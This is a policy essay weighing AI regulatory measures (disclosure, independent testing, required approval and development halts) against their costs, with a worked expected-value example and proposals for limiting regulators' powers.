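**Extraordinary scrutiny may entrench large companies.** A $50 million review would be a small expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. There is some evidence of this effect from Europe's data protection regulation, which came into force in 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that, within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. Both changes had mostly faded by the end of the year, except in advertising.

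AI rules can avoid some of this by applying only to the largest developers, as California's SB 53 does with its heaviest duties. Licensing threatens competition more than disclosure does, because a newcomer cannot operate until it has a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if everyone depends on a few models, a flaw in one of them can spread everywhere, as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

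**It may concentrate power in the executive.** This has already happened to some extent. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release as well. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government had also designated Anthropic's Claude a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use it. An interviewer for Persuasion remarked that this label is usually reserved for companies such as Huawei. These events are good evidence that officials will use whatever powers they have. But the officials used existing powers, so refusing to pass an AI law would not have stopped them.

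**Extraordinary scrutiny may push work to less careful developers or countries.** President Trump has warned that new rules would ruin American companies while China raced ahead. Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now* replies that the rules should include China. That is sensible, but it does not help until China agrees. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* puts Chinese models only a few months behind American ones, so a long American halt could give China the lead.

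Evidence from other industries gives only weak support to the warning that strict rules drive companies away. A 2017 review by the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict environmental rules moved some trade and jobs elsewhere, mostly in heavily polluting industries, but that the effect was small compared with other influences on where companies operate. AI companies also depend on particular staff, investors and data centres. They would be unlikely to give these up to avoid publishing a safety report, though they might well move to avoid a ban.

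Careless companies do not always win, either. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving car companies, became the leader, while Cruise fell behind after losing a licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety was part of the reason. But anyone can see a car crash and blame the manufacturer, whereas an AI company might take dangerous shortcuts for years without a visible accident.

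**Focusing on existential risk may draw attention from present harms.** The best evidence comes from three experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators' time is limited, however, so a bill on extinction can delay one on discrimination. Incident reports and whistleblower protection reduce this conflict because they can help with both kinds of harm.

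### Building capacity before restricting

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a way to prepare for a catastrophe without assuming that one is likely. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend lavishly on the ability to regulate well later, by hiring experts, collecting information from developers, testing models, improving security and protecting whistleblowers. These preparations take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will have to act in a hurry and with little knowledge.

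Winter and Bullock argue that the burden on companies would be negligible. Under a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months. This description understates the work, because the companies would also have to run the tests and write up the results, but they already run such tests. Audits would cost more, and Winter and Bullock give no measured figure for that cost.

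They also want regulators to be able to update their definitions. California's failed 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model whose final base training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have changed the limit much faster than a legislature, though with somewhat less democratic control.

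The weakest part of their case is the claim that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on these preparations. They write that a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. That reasoning would justify nearly any project, including useless ones that take experts away from better work. Their practical advice does not depend on this claim. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and even its budget is tiny compared with what the companies spend.

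Waiting also carries a risk, because the need for restriction may never become clear to everyone. Winter and Bullock propose writing some rules in advance that take effect only when a stated event occurs. A legislature can arrange such rules in increasingly strict steps and decide beforehand what evidence would justify each one.

### A ladder of measures

| Measure | Main cost | How easily a government can reverse it | Evidence it needs |
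|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff time, and some risk to trade secrets | Easily, although nobody can take back published secrets | A stated mechanism for serious harm, and informed people who take it seriously |
| Independent testing | Specialists, secure access and perhaps a short delay | Easily, since the contracts end and the knowledge remains | The same, plus a test that could reveal the danger |
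| Required approval | Delayed benefits, an advantage for large companies and mistaken refusals | With difficulty, once an agency and its licence holders have an interest in keeping it | Test results, incidents or gaps in a safety case that worry sceptics too |
| Halt | All the benefits for as long as it lasts, and perhaps a lead for careless rivals | Quickly in law, but lost time and lives do not come back | Strong evidence of grave danger that milder measures cannot contain, and a good chance that rivals will stop |

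Delay causes harm that regulators easily overlook. An article in American Affairs criticizes American officials for assessing the Covid-19 vaccine without counting the people who would die while waiting for it.

Approval requirements are harder to repeal than they seem. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems tend to persist, and they note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A legislature that adopts licensing as a temporary precaution may therefore keep it for decades.

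### One release at both ends of the range

Suppose a company wants to release a powerful new model, and credible estimates of the chance that the release will cause an existential catastrophe range from 0.01% to 5%. Suppose also that the model would be worth $50 billion a month to Americans, or about 2% of GDP, and that their lives are worth $4.4 quadrillion in total, as before. The break-even rule then gives the net value of each measure.

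The figures in the first three columns below are invented for the example. Testing happens while the company prepares its launch, so it causes no delay. Approval takes three months. The halt lasts two years and removes only half of the risk, because some of the danger returns when it ends.

| Measure | Share of the risk removed | Risk added elsewhere | Cost | Net value at 0.01% | Net value at 5% |
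|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 0.1% | None | $5 million | $435 million | $220 billion |
| Independent testing | 1% | None | $50 million | $4.35 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| Required approval | 10% | 0.01 percentage points | $150 billion | Minus $546 billion | $21 trillion |
| Two-year halt | 50% | 1 percentage point | $1.2 trillion | Minus $45 trillion | $65 trillion |

Disclosure and testing are worthwhile at every probability in the range, so a legislator can require both without deciding which estimate is right. Approval becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 0.13%, and the halt only at about 2%.

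The design of a measure can matter as much as the estimate of the danger. Even if that estimate were 0.01%, the low end of the range, requiring official approval would be worthwhile if officials decided within a week and their involvement added no risk elsewhere. At the same estimate, testing would not be worthwhile if it delayed the launch by more than about two and a half days.

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends mostly on the risk from rivals. Without that risk, a halt would be worthwhile at any probability of catastrophe above about 0.05%. But the figure of one percentage point for the added risk from rivals could also be too low. If this model is dangerous because nobody knows how to control such systems, a rival's version will be dangerous too. If the added risk from rivals were half the risk of the release, it would cancel the benefit of the halt at every probability, including 5%.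 Anyone proposing a halt therefore has to explain how it would bind rivals.

A legislator could average the two estimates, but a fairer rule is to adopt the measures that are worthwhile under both and to require new evidence before going further. The average is about 2.5%, which would justify the halt, but nearly all of it comes from the higher estimate. If averaging settled the matter, someone could always win the argument by naming a larger number. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons is strongest here.

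Testing can supply that evidence. The better of the two tests considered earlier catches 80% of dangerous models and raises false alarms for 1% of safe ones. After an alarm, a sceptic who had put the risk at 0.01% should raise that estimate to about 0.8%, which is high enough to justify required approval but not a two-year halt. After a clean result, a pessimist who had put the risk at 5% should lower that estimate to about 1%, which no longer justifies the halt.

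No one has shown that any test for loss of control is this accurate. With the weaker test, which catches 10% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones, a clean result would leave the pessimist's estimate of the risk at about 4.7%. The rule may also let a very dangerous release go ahead if the pessimist is right from the start but the sceptics have not yet seen enough to change their minds. A power to delay a release briefly while testers investigate an alarm would reduce that danger with far less disruption than a halt.

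### Limits on the reviewer

The officials who hold these powers can also misjudge a danger or use it as a pretext, so the law should limit officials as well as developers.

The powers should come from legislation. Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposals, although a sudden loss of control might require a president to act quickly. They think the dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can turn such powers against a company whose views it dislikes. A statute could instead allow a short suspension in defined circumstances and require a judge's approval to extend it.

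Legislation is slow, and the president can veto it, but the milder forms of scrutiny are popular. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. The organisation, which campaigns for such rules, thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports might win enough votes in Congress to override a veto, but is less hopeful about strong restrictions.

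Restrictive powers should also expire. A halt could lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with fresh evidence, and an approval system could end after three years unless the legislature voted to keep it. Expiry dates are not a complete answer, since Congress set them for several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and then repeatedly renewed those powers before letting some lapse in 2020. But each renewal required a vote, whereas open-ended powers would have continued without one.

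A developer should be able to challenge a restriction in court, as people did with the limits on encryption. Judges can ask whether officials applied the standard in the law, had evidence for their finding and considered a milder measure, without having to decide whether the model is safe. If the evidence would help an attacker, a judge can examine it in private.

Officials should also publish their reasons. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, it cited national security, and informal talks ended the suspension. In a published decision, officials would have had to explain which danger they had found, why a milder measure would not be enough, and what had changed when they lifted the order.
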